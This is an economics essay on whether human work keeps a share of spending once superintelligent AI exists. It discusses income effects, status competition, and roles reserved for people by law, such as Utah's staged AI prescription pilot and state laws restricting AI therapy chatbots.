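About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900. Fewer than 2 percent do now, although Americans eat more (Imas, *What will be scarce?*). Workers moved into factories, and later into shops, offices, schools and hospitals. Americans spent most of their money on physical goods in 1929 and now spend about two thirds of it on services (Brian Albrecht, *You are not a horse*, 2026). Economists call these shifts structural change and explain them by two effects.

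The price effect is one force that could shift spending toward human work. Suppose a family spends $200 a year on ten shirts and ten haircuts, at $10 each, and then a machine brings the price of a shirt down to $1. If the family still wants one haircut for every shirt, it can now afford 18 of each, and haircuts take 91 percent of the money instead of half. Barbers' pay also tends to rise, because barbershops have to keep staff from leaving for the shirt factory, where each worker now produces more. Work that is hard to automate therefore gets more expensive compared with everything else, which is known as Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol.

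The price effect can also go the other way. When power looms made cloth cheap, people bought so much more of it that textile employment rose for decades before falling, according to research by James Bessen that Albrecht cites.

The other is the income effect, which occurs even if prices don't change. If the family's budget doubles to $400, it might buy 12 shirts and 28 haircuts. Haircuts then make up 70 percent of its spending, up from half. Spending on them has grown faster than income, which means their income elasticity is above one. For food it is below one, because people can only eat so much.

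Superintelligence would remove part of Baumol's mechanism. A fully automated shirt factory wouldn't compete for workers, so barbershops wouldn't have to raise pay to keep their barbers, and most customers could go to a robot barber instead. Human haircuts would stay expensive only if enough people wanted a human barber and could pay for one. The income effect therefore matters more for the future of human work, and it seems to have mattered more in the past too.

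*Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) estimates both effects in 39 countries since the Second World War. It attributes over 73 percent of the movement of workers between sectors within countries to income effects. An earlier draft put the share at over 75 percent, the figure Imas and Albrecht use. For the average American household, the paper estimates an income elasticity of 0.37 for agricultural products, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. When such a household's total spending rises by 10 percent, its spending on services rises by about 12 percent and on food by about 4 percent.

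The 73 percent figure is uncertain. It is a share of the change that the model predicts, and the model explains only 57 percent of the variation in service employment relative to manufacturing. The economist Timo Boppart found that the two effects were about equally important in the United States. Comin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to Boppart's assumption that buyers of services respond less and less to prices as the economy grows.

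The elasticity for services also moves closer to one as countries get richer. Comin and colleagues calculate 1.29 for Tanzania in 2000 but only 1.04 for the Netherlands. This is partly arithmetic, since services can't keep growing much faster than total spending once they make up most of it. At 1.04, even a tenfold rise in income would increase services' share of spending by only about a tenth. In rich countries, a large gain for human work would therefore have to come mostly from people changing which services they buy. Some services, such as streaming and cloud storage, employ very few people per dollar spent.

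### Imas's case for human services

Imas expects spending to shift toward what he calls the relational sector, where the human provider is part of what customers buy. As AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people's real incomes rise. If they want more human attention as they get richer, they will spend a growing share of their money on care, teaching, hospitality, therapy and craft. These services are also the hardest to automate, because a machine version would lack the human provider that customers want.

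In a 2022 government survey of American households, the richest fifth spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. If the richest fifth spent six times as much on something, it would take up 1.4 times as large a share of their budget as of the poorest fifth's. Imas adds that relational services already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

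However, only people can currently provide most of these services. Parents who pay for a private school may care more about small classes and good exam results than about whether the teachers are human. If an AI tutor taught better, some might pay for that instead. The survey shows that richer people want more education and meals out, but not how much of this demand depends on people providing them.

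Imas claims that labor's share of all income can shrink without vanishing, not that it will rise or hold steady. If half of all spending went to the relational sector, and 40 percent of that went to wages, labor's share would be 20 percent even if the rest of the economy employed nobody. That would still be a lot of work, though it is a third of the 60 percent that workers receive today on the measure Korinek and colleagues use.

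Whether spending shifts toward human work depends on who has the money. A reader commented that the essay assumes ordinary people will share in the gains from AI, and doubted that this would happen in the United States. If a few owners receive most of the income, their demand for teachers and nurses will soon reach a limit, since they have only so many children and illnesses. Imas also worries that developing countries that live by making goods for rich ones could lose those exports to AI before they are rich enough to support many human services themselves.

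### Why labor's share fell anyway

*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Joachim Hubmer, 2023) found the same pattern in data on all US consumer spending. Richer households spend a larger fraction of their money on labor-intensive goods and services, where more of the price goes to wages. Economic growth should therefore raise labor's share of income.

But the US labor share was roughly stable until about 1980 and has fallen since. Hubmer attributes this to businesses replacing workers with equipment as equipment got cheaper. For decades this roughly offset the effect of spending shifting toward human work, and then it began to outweigh it. Labor's share fell most in the production of goods that rely heavily on equipment.

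Technology still seems to outweigh any shift in spending toward human work. *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low* (McGeever, 2026) put that share at 53.8 percent in February, and it has since fallen further. The economist Gregory Daco said of the decline, "I don't think there's a floor" (Roytburg, 2026). But Goos and van't Klooster (2026), in *Latent changes in the labour share*, conclude that an endless decline isn't inevitable. They find that changes in what Americans buy have had little overall effect on the share only because large shifts toward and away from labor-intensive industries offset each other, and that balance could change.

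Hubmer's finding supports Imas less than it first appears to, because labor-intensive goods needn't be relational. A car finished by hand counts as labor-intensive even if its owner would have been just as happy with one finished by robots. If robots could do the same job, rich people might keep buying such cars without paying any workers.

### How a mild taste could take over the economy

Trammell's essay for Forethought concludes that labor's share will probably approach zero, but it starts with an example in which the opposite happens. People's satisfaction, u, depends on the amount of machine-made goods, K, and the amount of human work, L, that each person buys:

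u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

The first part can never exceed 10, and the second can never exceed 1. People in this example could live very well without any human work, and even an unlimited amount would add only a little to their lives.

People divide their money so that the last dollar they spend on each thing adds the same satisfaction. Prices are therefore proportional to what one more unit adds, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human work. Multiplying each price by the quantity gives total spending on it. If there is one unit of human work per person (L = 1), labor's share of spending is

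e^(−1) ÷ (e^(−1) + 10K × e^(−K)).

When K is 2, people spend 0.37 on human work for every 2.71 they spend on machine-made goods, so labor's share is 12 percent. It rises to 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. Machine-made goods become so plentiful that each doubling of their quantity cuts their price by much more than half, so total spending on them falls sharply. Trammell imagines people who own warehouses full of cars, clothes and food, where anyone who likes concerts even slightly would rather have a ticket than a second set of full warehouses.

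Human work is also a luxury in this example. When K averages 5, a person with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys no human work, while someone extremely rich spends about five sixths of their budget on it. Imas sees the same pattern in household surveys.

### What if machines keep inventing things?

The result depends on the ceiling of 10, which means that no quantity of machine-made goods can raise satisfaction beyond a certain point. That is plausible for any fixed list of goods. But inventors keep adding to the list, and superintelligent machines would be very good at inventing. Trammell therefore replaces the first part of the formula with

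N(1 − e^(−K/N)),

where the ceiling, N, rises as new goods appear. One more unit of machine-made goods now adds e^(−K/N). If N grows in step with K, so that N = K, this is always e^(−1), however much the machines produce. That is also what one more unit of human work adds, so the two have the same price. With one unit of human work and K units of machine-made goods, labor's share is 1 ÷ (1 + K), which approaches zero.

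| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Labor's share if the ceiling is fixed | Labor's share if the ceiling rises in step with K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 33% |
| 5 | 52% | 17% |
| 10 | 99% | 9% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 1% |

The two columns start at different levels because the formulas weight machine-made goods differently, so the direction each column moves is what matters.

Invention has to be fast for this to work. If the ceiling rises only with the square root of K, it reaches 10 when K is 100, and labor's share is back at 99 percent. But this calculation leaves out what the owners of the machines earn from inventing. If patents or trade secrets let them collect the full value of what another machine adds, including the new goods it helps to invent, labor's share when K is 100 would be about 7 percent. Trammell expects research and development to take a growing share of income. Spending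 on it has already risen from less than 1 percent of US output before 1950 to 3.5 percent today.

### Mongolia and Coca-Cola

Trammell thinks history favors the rising ceiling, because people keep inventing new goods to spend money on. Singers receive almost none of what people spend today, although an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that songs would eventually take nearly all of it. The economist could have reasoned that herders would get better at producing horses, cheese and yurts until people had enough of them, while a song would take as much singing as ever. But people also invented cars and smartphones, and most of us would rather have our first car than twice as many horses.

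Oil, once mainly a lamp fuel, is another example. Its share of the economy rose while production grew a thousandfold, because people invented engines and plastics that needed it. Without new uses, its price would have collapsed as production grew. Trammell expects superintelligent machines to be even more versatile, and reads Hubmer's results the same way. Hubmer's model has 362 categories of goods, but each combines older products with a stream of newer ones, which have on average needed more capital and less labor.

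But until now, new goods have also created work, because people built the cars and designed the smartphones. In *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, Struck and Velic (2019) attribute labor's large share of income after centuries of automation to a shift in demand toward increasingly sophisticated goods. The Mongolian example shows that invention can keep singers' share of spending near zero, but invention did not reduce labor's overall share to near zero over the same thousand years. It would do so only if machines made the new goods too, which superintelligence would allow.

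Human workers would then be in a position closer to Coca-Cola's. Its original drink had over 50 percent of US soda sales in 1940 and has under 20 percent today, although the company could make as much as was profitable and nobody else could sell it. Its share fell because other companies kept inventing drinks that some people liked better, at least some of the time, not because customers stopped liking Coke. Trammell thinks the same will happen to human work once the only thing that sets it apart is that a human did it.

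The analogy is good for work that people buy as one pleasure among many, but it is less convincing where no substitute seems to satisfy the same want. Trammell grants that even a quintillion-dollar effort might not produce entertainment that people prefer to watching Lionel Messi or the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Machines could still draw spending away from football by making a product of any kind that fans would rather spend the money on.

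### The time that people take up

Even free human services cost the customer time. Trammell would pay not to watch most films, even most of the mildly enjoyable ones, because they take time away from something else. If machines offered far better ways to spend an evening, people might turn down a free concert by human musicians. To show this, Trammell changes the formula to

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L,

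where L is now the fraction of their time that people spend on human services, and N is the quality of what machines offer. All of a person's time is worth 1 if they spend it with human providers and N(1 − e^(−K)) if they spend it on machine-made experiences. With N = 2 and K = 1, the second figure is 1.26, so people spend no time at all on human services, whatever the price.

This objection is more serious for workers than the others. New goods could reduce labor's share while wages kept rising, but if customers no longer wanted to spend any time on human services, the people who provide them would earn nothing from that work. The same reasoning applies to anything else customers have in limited supply, since a human-cooked dinner uses up appetite that could have gone to a better one, and a handmade chair takes up room in the house.

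The formula exaggerates because it assumes that each additional hour is worth as much as the last. After ten hours of excellent machine-made entertainment, most people would probably want human company. Some human work also takes little of the buyer's time. A musician can put years of practice into a three-minute song, and a nanny gives parents more free time, though the child still spends the day with her. People who no longer had to work would also have perhaps 40 more hours a week to fill.

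But they needn't pay anyone to fill them. One reader objected to Trammell that a robot tantra workshop isn't a tantra workshop, and that almost everyone would choose a future with other people over one in which they were the only human. That is surely true, but people can get a lot of company from friends and family, who would also have more free time. A preference for human company supports paid work only when strangers offer something friends can't, such as skill, or when people have no friends nearby.

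### What counts as human work?

Imas answers Trammell at the end of *What will be scarce?*, first suggesting that they are asking different questions. Trammell asks where labor's share ends up in the very long run, while Imas asks what people in rich countries will buy as AI makes ordinary goods cheap. Trammell replied in the comments that AI will also speed up the invention of new goods, which Imas's formal model leaves out, and that any prediction of labor's share has to include this effect. Imas agreed that the essay had overstated the difference between their questions. They disagree about whether new goods will outweigh the shift toward human services.

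Imas and Trammell also disagree about what the spending of today's rich shows about the future. Imas notes that billionaires could buy any machine-made product, yet many choose handmade clothes, original art and meals prepared by hand. Trammell objects that the rich have spent more on human work than the poor since the Dark Ages. People are hundreds of times richer now, but human performers still get almost none of their spending. Trammell argues that using billionaires to predict future spending is like using someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England to predict what an American on $40,000 buys in 2026.

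Imas replied that medieval nobles had no machine-made alternative, so their spending is much weaker evidence than that of today's rich, who have plenty of alternatives and still choose people. This is a fair point about goods like shirts and furniture. Factories did replace most weavers and carpenters, but Imas argues that this happened while most households were too poor to pay extra for handmade things. The point is less convincing for services, because nobody can yet buy a robot that cooks, nurses and teaches better than the people billionaires employ.

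Imas and Trammell disagree mainly about which jobs to count as relational. Imas thinks counting only performers is far too narrow, because care, education, hospitality and therapy are also partly relational. Machines may take over the paperwork and the diagnosis, but Imas expects customers to come to pay mainly for the human part. Trammell accepted that if medicine and coffee shops count, the relational share of spending may have risen over time and might keep rising.

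The answer depends a lot on how much of a nurse's pay is for being human. Suppose $600 of a $1,000 hospital bill goes to staff, but patients would pay only $50 more for human nurses than for equally good robots. A count of today's spending would treat the whole $600 as demand for human work, but only $50 of it would remain once robots were cheap. The human part might become most of what nurses do and still be worth far less than their pay today. Nobody has measured this premium for the 50 million workers Imas counts.

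### How close to zero?

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), published in January before this exchange, was a reply to an earlier essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Historically, capital has received a fairly stable 30 to 40 percent of income. As people built more machines, the return on each one fell, which kept the owners from taking a growing share. Albrecht accepts that AI could weaken this mechanism and that capital's share might rise to 70 or 80 percent. But labor's share would reach zero only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in everything or capital kept growing forever.

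Albrecht doubts that capital will grow forever, because investors stop adding machines when the return gets too low. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want another 3 percent for waiting, each new machine has to earn more than 33 percent a year, no matter how many machines already exist.

The long stability of labor's share of income is weak evidence about superintelligence because, as Trammell and Patel argue, extra hammers are worth little without extra workers to use them, but robots can do the work themselves. The argument about hardware is also less decisive than it looks. Chips lose value quickly because newer ones do more for the same money, so total computing capacity can keep growing even as every chip becomes obsolete. Albrecht is right, though, that a rising capital share could level off well short of 100 percent, for example if land or energy ran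 short. Some of the income would then go to owners of land and energy, which wouldn't necessarily help workers.

In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht replies to Trammell's later essay by calculating a minimum for labor's share. If only 15 percent of spending goes to services like elder care, surgery and live performance, and at least 30 percent of that money pays for human labor, labor's share can't fall below 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent. Albrecht argues that Trammell's argument works only if machine-made goods draw spending away from every kind of human work at once.

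The 4.5 percent is a minimum only if the 15 and 30 percent figures hold, and Trammell doubts that they do. But Trammell and Albrecht are closer than they sound. Trammell had already said that a labor share below 5 percent would raise almost the same concerns about inheritance and concentrated power as a share of zero. Albrecht argues that a small share of a huge economy can still be a lot of money. If output grew a hundredfold, 4.5 percent of it would be 7.5 times what all workers earn today.

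### Data that would help

Whether human work keeps a large share of spending depends mostly on whether AI keeps inventing things that people prefer to human company and performance. Nobody can survey demand for goods that don't exist yet, but better data on recent decades would show whether spending has been shifting toward human work or away from it.

The most useful comparison would be between households with the same real income in different decades. Imas compares rich and poor households at one time, which can't show whether new goods are drawing both away from human services. If a family on $100,000 in today's money spends a smaller share on human services than a family with the same buying power did in 1990, that would support Trammell. Comin and colleagues found that the difference between what richer and poorer Americans buy was similar before and after 2005, but their method removes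 any change that affects all households equally, which would include much of the effect of new goods.

Researchers would also need to separate services that people want from a human from those that merely employ a lot of humans. The best time to test this is when a machine version becomes better and cheaper than the human one, as may soon happen with taxis and tutoring. If spending on human tutors held up for years afterward, Imas's broad definition would look right. Counting tutors wouldn't be enough, because their number could stay the same while their pay fell.

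Time diaries could test Trammell's argument about time, especially diaries of people who don't need to work, such as well-off retirees. If they spent more and more of their week on AI entertainment, it would matter whether those hours came from television or from restaurants, classes and concerts. There is little evidence so far. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* found some reassurance in the fall of OpenAI's video app Sora to 59th place in Apple's App Store, well behind many apps full of human-made posts. But one early app is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could make, and most of the people who write those posts are unpaid.

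## Does competition for status create jobs or only raise prices?

No invention can make everyone richer than their neighbors, so people who compete for status will still have something to spend money on when machines have made ordinary goods almost free. In 1899 the American economist Thorstein Veblen called buying things to display rank "conspicuous consumption." He argued that economic growth could never satisfy the desire for rank, because each person wants to have more than the others.

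Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). People value these goods for how they compare with what others have, so not everyone can have more of them. In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, Hirsch argues that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for social distinction, exclusive access or leadership positions. In *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, Lee (2016) finds the book needlessly gloomy but accepts that some goods are in limited supply. Every American family might own a car, but not every family can have a vacation home in the Hamptons or a child at Harvard.

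Whether competition for positional goods helps workers depends on what people bid for.

### How much do people care about rank?

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 students and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health. It asked whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income.

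A larger survey found less concern for rank. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 people in Germany to choose between earning 3,000 euros a month while others earned 2,000, and earning 4,000 while others earned 6,000. About 33 percent chose 3,000, giving up a quarter of their income to be ahead. For leisure, 25 percent made the equivalent choice. A child's intelligence was the only item for which more people chose being ahead of others than chose having more.

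These choices cost the participants nothing, but they seem to reflect concern about rank, since people who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose being ahead. People who were satisfied with their income may also have cared more about rank, though this was clear in only one version of the analysis. If this is right, rank could matter more as people get richer. In T-shirt auctions by Imas and Madarasz, bids rose when some people couldn't take part, which suggests that people will also pay real money for exclusivity.

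### Beach houses and cooks

Suppose a town auctions 100 identical beachfront houses and 1,000 families want one. The 100 highest bidders each pay $1 million, the most the 101st family would have paid. Then every family's income doubles, and each is willing to pay twice as much. The price rises to $2 million and the town receives an extra $100 million, but the same families get the houses and the higher price creates no jobs.

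Now suppose the families compete for human cooks. Robots cook better, but a human cook impresses the neighbors because not everyone can have one. At first 100 people work as cooks for $50,000 a year each. When incomes double, families bid up the pay, which attracts another 200 people to the work. For all 300 to find jobs, pay has to settle at what less eager families will offer, say $70,000. The town now has 300 cooks instead of 100, and together they earn $21 million a year instead of $5 million.

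If nobody else had been able to cook, pay would have doubled to $100,000 and the number of jobs would have stayed the same. Competition among diners can likewise make a celebrity chef very rich, but it can't create more jobs because nobody else can fill that chef's role. Competition for status therefore creates jobs only if people compete for human time and more people can supply it.

The number of people also limits how many jobs competition for status can create. A family can employ three cooks only if other families have fewer, and if every family had a cook, having one would not raise a family's status.

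Competition for beach houses might create some jobs indirectly, because the sellers could spend their gains on hiring cooks. But they could just as easily buy machines.

### When everything else is free

In *A world without work?*, Alfano and Maffettone (2025) argue that the desire for status would keep people employed even if goods cost nothing. They imagine that everyone owns a machine that can make any product and provide most services for free. Today a pair of Prada sneakers costs 870 euros, and people can see from the logo that it was expensive. The sneakers would no longer set their owner apart if anyone could have a perfect copy. But people's time would still be limited, so those who wanted to stand out would look for goods and services that took up somebody else's time.

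The workers wouldn't need wages to buy goods, because they would have the machine too. They would want other people's time. A cook might work for a violinist in return for lessons, but if the violinist didn't need a cook, the cook would have to find someone else to trade with. Alfano and Maffettone therefore expect money and a labor market to survive.

Catalini and colleagues similarly predict that handmade goods and live theater will sell partly because they are inefficient. Knitting a scarf or pouring a coffee by hand will be a kind of performance that shows the buyer another person has spent time on them.

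Alfano and Maffettone point out that people already pay more for handmade furniture and clothes. They also mention that Charles Tyrwhitt, a British shirtmaker, offers embroidered initials to make its shirts look handmade when they aren't. This shows that people admire handwork, but also that some are happy with a cheap imitation. If the aim is to impress others, a convincing fake works as well as the real thing. Alfano and Maffettone concede that their argument would fail if the machine could copy human beings. A robot butler that the neighbors mistook for a human might weaken it nearly as much.

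People could also compete for things other than human time. Alfano and Maffettone use Van Gogh's paintings as an example of a good whose supply can't grow, and their machine couldn't make another original. Trammell's Forethought essay adds natural beaches, historical artifacts and cleared flight paths for private jets. It's hard to predict which of these the rich would prefer. None of them makes up much of the economy today, but neither does human performance, since wages in all of arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 percent of US output.

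### Competing to be the richest

Trammell's main reply is that people can compete for status by owning things instead of hiring people. Some rich people buy sports teams, racehorses or newspapers, and accept a lower return because owning them is impressive. Others want to rank higher on the list of the world's richest people, and their best strategy is to reinvest everything.

Over time, the people who compete by investing will own a growing share of the wealth. Suppose two heirs each have $1 billion, which earns 10 percent a year. One spends half the income on a human entourage and reinvests the rest, while the other reinvests all of it.

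| | Yearly spending on the entourage | Share of the heirs' combined income |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $50 million | 25% |
| After 50 years | $570 million | 4% |
| After 100 years | $6.6 billion | 0.5% |

Spending on the entourage grows more than a hundredfold in a century, so its members could be very well paid. But nearly all the income goes to the heir who never hires anyone. Trammell notes that two people competing in this way could in principle bring capital's share of income close to 100 percent, once machines can build more machines without human help.

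This assumes that a family keeps saving for a century. The investor's grandchildren might prefer to spend the money on parties, or a government might tax the fortune. Some assets that bring status also need human workers: a football club needs players, and the owner of a famous restaurant may want human waiters. Trammell is probably right that investment will draw money away from human work, but some of the money spent on assets will still go to workers.

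### Contests between machines

People also spend money trying to win contests in which they don't mind who does the work. Trammell's examples include lawsuits, marketing, military equipment and cybersecurity. In a contest, having twice as much of something doesn't help if your opponent has twice as much too, so demand can stay high however cheap it becomes.

Suppose two companies are fighting over $100 million, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the legal work. Each does best by spending $25 million. At that point, another $1 million would raise a side's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth about $1 million. If machines then make legal work a thousand times cheaper, each company buys a thousand times as much of it, still spends $25 million, and still has an even chance of winning.

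Trammell treats this as a natural middle case, in which spending on a contest stays constant as a share of the economy. If the evidence would decide a lawsuit anyway, extra legal work soon becomes useless and spending falls. In war, by contrast, if the side with the larger force is almost certain to win, each side has a reason to keep adding to its forces, and military spending could grow as a share of income.

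Today such contests employ many lawyers, marketers and soldiers. A superintelligence would do these jobs better, and a company that hired human lawyers out of kindness would probably lose. Some contests might still need people, for example if voters trusted human campaigners more than machines. But these contests would mostly create demand for compute.

### Stars and servants

Even when people compete to buy human work, the pay may go to very few workers. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why technology can create superstars. Once recordings let the best singer reach everyone, few listeners will choose a slightly worse one at the same price.

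Music streaming shows how steeply earnings can fall with rank. Relix's *Spotify Announce Record-Breaking Royalty Payouts in 2026 Loud & Clear Report* (2026) and Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated 10m each from Spotify last year* give these figures for 2025. Each row includes the artists in the rows above it.

| Royalties from Spotify in 2025 | Number of artists |
|---|---|
| More than $10 million | 80 |
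| More than $1 million | 1,500 |
| At least $100,000 | 13,800 |
| At least $10,000 | 81,100 |

The 81,100 artists in the last row are only 0.62 percent of those who upload music to Spotify. The top 1,500 must have generated at least $2.2 billion, about a fifth of the roughly $11 billion that Spotify paid out, according to TechRadar's *20 years ago this industry was fighting for survival*. Record companies and others take a share of these royalties, so the artists themselves earned less. But many uploaders are hobbyists, and musicians can also earn money from concerts.

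A bigger market makes room for more stars. In 2015 only one artist generated more than $10 million on Spotify, and 7,800 generated at least $100,000. Spotify reports that the artists who generated more than $500,000 in 2025 came from 75 countries, up from 66 the year before. Different audiences want different singers, so the best singer in one language or style doesn't take the whole market. But nearly all who try still earn very little. Football is even more selective. Music Business Worldwide cites 128,694 male professionals among 240 million registered players, or about one in 1,900.

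Personal service spreads pay among more workers, because a cook or companion can't work for a million households at once. But if only a few households are rich, most people may have to compete for jobs with a small number of employers. Suppose one household in 100 owns nearly everything, and each of the other 99 has one person looking for work. If the rich household employs 20 people, the other 79 will offer to do the same jobs for less. The household might hire 30 people to outdo another rich family that has 25, but it would need to hire 99 to employ everyone.

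A commenter on Imas's essay fears "servitude", a feudal economy in which most people compete to serve a small elite. This seems most likely if the workers have no other income, because someone who needs the job to eat has little say over the hours, the pay or how the employer behaves.

Alfano and Maffettone's machine would put workers in a much stronger position. They compare it to a generous basic income, which would let people turn down jobs they disliked. A rich family would then have to offer enough to tempt someone who already lived well. Some inequality would remain, because buyers would value some people's time more than others', but nobody would have to be a servant to survive. Competition for status could therefore produce decent or miserable jobs, depending largely on what workers own or receive from the government.

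### Is the work worth doing?

Workers might be dispirited to know that their employer mainly wants to show off. Alfano and Maffettone reply that status is an important human want, and that some people would find purpose in helping others satisfy it. They add that much of the work in rich countries already serves customers who have more than they need.

The buyer's motive may matter less than what the worker does all day. A violinist can enjoy playing at a party even if the host hired her to impress the guests. A doorman hired because the family next door has one would find it harder to enjoy standing by a door for eight hours.

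Competition for status can harm society because one person's gain in rank is another's loss. In *Technological Advance, Social Fragmentation and Welfare*, Bosworth and Snower (2021) model how this could make people worse off as technology improves. Better technology makes goods cheaper, but friendship takes about as much time as ever. People therefore put more effort into earning and buying, and care about a smaller circle of others. They also compare themselves with more outsiders, so each person's status goods make more people feel poorer. Once status goods make up a large enough share of output, these losses outweigh the benefit of having more useful things.

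Based on rough figures for the United Kingdom, Bosworth and Snower suggest that this could happen in practice. Their result depends on a sharp division between a group whose members wish one another well and outsiders whom the members want to beat. Bosworth and Snower admit that this division is a drastic simplification. They favor policies that support communities and don't want to stop technological progress.

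Bidding for beach houses only moves money from buyers to sellers, but hiring people for status also uses up their time. The 200 new cooks spend their working days making meals that robots would have made better, and the town's families end up ranked much as they were before. If the cooks would otherwise have spent that time with friends or on their own projects, the town may be worse off for having created the jobs.

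The cooks need an income, but a tax could provide one without using up their time. If the government took half of each winning bid for a beach house, the families would still bid $2 million and the same ones would win. Each seller would get $1 million, the same as before incomes doubled, and the town would have $100 million to share out.

Even with taxes, people would still want to outrank one another and might look for other ways to do it. Alfano and Maffettone point out that showing off through consumption is at least better than open conflict.

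## Which roles might be kept for people by law or moral conviction?

Law, custom and moral conviction reserve some roles for humans, whatever an individual customer would choose. A diner who hires a human cook can switch to a robot at any time, but a defendant can't ask for a robot judge, however fair it would be, because the law gives the job to a person. Machines can't undercut the people in these reserved roles, so the cost of compute doesn't limit their pay.

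### Why it might have to be a person

Susskind bases his moral limits on several reasons for thinking that a human ought to perform a task. One is responsibility. When a decision ruins somebody's life, they may want a person to answer for it, and blaming a machine seems pointless. Another is solidarity. The philosopher John Tasioulas, whom Susskind quotes, argues that a human judge and defendant share a bond because both are rational beings. Some followers of Immanuel Kant add that a machine could only imitate moral judgment.

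Democracy also rests on the idea that some decisions belong to the people who have to live with them, even if somebody wiser would decide better. Patients rely on the same idea when they refuse treatment. It gives people a say in decisions but doesn't necessarily give them paid work, since citizens aren't usually paid to vote in elections.

Susskind predicts how long a reason for keeping a role human will last by asking whether it also depends on results. If people want human judges because humans can explain their decisions, that reason fails once machines explain theirs better. This may not take long, since doctors, for example, often end up appealing to instinct when they have to justify a diagnosis. A reason unrelated to results, such as solidarity, remains just as good however capable machines become.

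Even people who have such a reason for keeping a role human may waver. If human judges convicted 1,000 innocent people a year and machines would convict 10, insisting on human judges would mean accepting 990 extra wrongful convictions for the sake of solidarity with the accused. Susskind expects superintelligence to test these moral beliefs severely.

The need for someone to be responsible is only a partial reason to keep a role for people. If we blame people to make them careful, that reason disappears once machines are more careful, but it remains if victims deserve to have a person answer to them.

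### From jurors to guardians

Jurors may be the clearest example of a role kept for people, because they aren't chosen for their skill. The argument for human judges depends on the type of case. Many people would be horrified if a machine sent someone to prison, but two companies arguing over an invoice mostly want a quick and correct answer. They could agree in advance to accept a machine's decision, and the courts would then lose that work even if the law on who may be a judge stayed the same.

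Elected officials are also well protected, since voters may want one of their own to represent them even if a machine would write better laws. But their advisers and clerks have no such protection. (Whether people should keep ultimate authority over AI is a bigger question than who holds these jobs.)

A religious rite may count only if the right person performs it, as in Benzell's example of the kohen and the five silver coins, so even better machines couldn't replace clergy in performing it. Machines could still write sermons and comfort the sick, which probably take up more of a priest's week than rites do.

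Many people also feel strongly that a human should decide whether to kill. But if one side's weapons wait five seconds for an officer's approval and the other side's don't, the first side may lose. An army might therefore stop requiring human approval unless its opponents agreed to require it too. The requirement would also preserve very few jobs, because one officer can approve an attack by a thousand drones.

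Guardians make decisions for children, or for adults who can't decide for themselves. Results matter a great deal because the people in their care often can't complain about neglect or theft. A machine that never stole would be attractive, though many people would still want a child to have a guardian who loved them. Most guardians are relatives, so even a strict rule requiring human guardians would create few paid jobs.

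The moral case for reserving a role for people is weakest for doctors who sign prescriptions, since most patients just want the right medicine. Theirs is also the first of these roles to face a serious legal experiment.

### Utah lets go in stages

In October 2025 Utah agreed to let an AI made by the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces human review in stages. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they check every renewal afterward, and after that they check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

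In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic AI program. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), Utah's Division of Professional Licensing answered that doctors were still checking every renewal and reminded the board that its role was advisory.

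The state has since made the first stage stricter. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 checked prescriptions before it can move on, according to the Utah AI office's FAQ. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that no incident reported by the spring posed more than a "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects to the design itself, because human review becomes occasional instead of continuous.

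In October, Utah nonetheless approved three more health pilots that could eventually let AI treat patients without human review, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. One AI, from Nolla Health, diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams for it, starting at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. At first, two doctors must approve each prescription. The AI can move to the next stage only if it agrees with doctors at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases and never misses a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing.

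The Utah AI office demands more evidence when a mistake would be worse or harder to reverse, but it says that "nothing is excluded forever". Its rule is based entirely on results. By Susskind's test, the rule protects doctors only until machines have been shown to perform well enough, and a superintelligence would meet that standard quickly.

### Other states hold on to therapy

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, is meant to ensure that qualified professionals provide all therapy. Therapists may use AI for administrative and support work, but AI may not make therapeutic decisions. Nevada passed a similar law the same year, with fines of up to $15,000 per violation, according to Quartz (2026).

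Five more states restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2026, mostly by relying on their existing power to license therapists, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Colorado now requires a licensed human to provide all psychotherapy. Vermont's law bars companies from offering mental health services unless a professional provides them, with an exception involving research review boards (Digital Health Insights, 2026). Lawmakers are now considering rules for AI in nursing and legal services too, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Utah allows therapy chatbots as long as they disclose that they are software.

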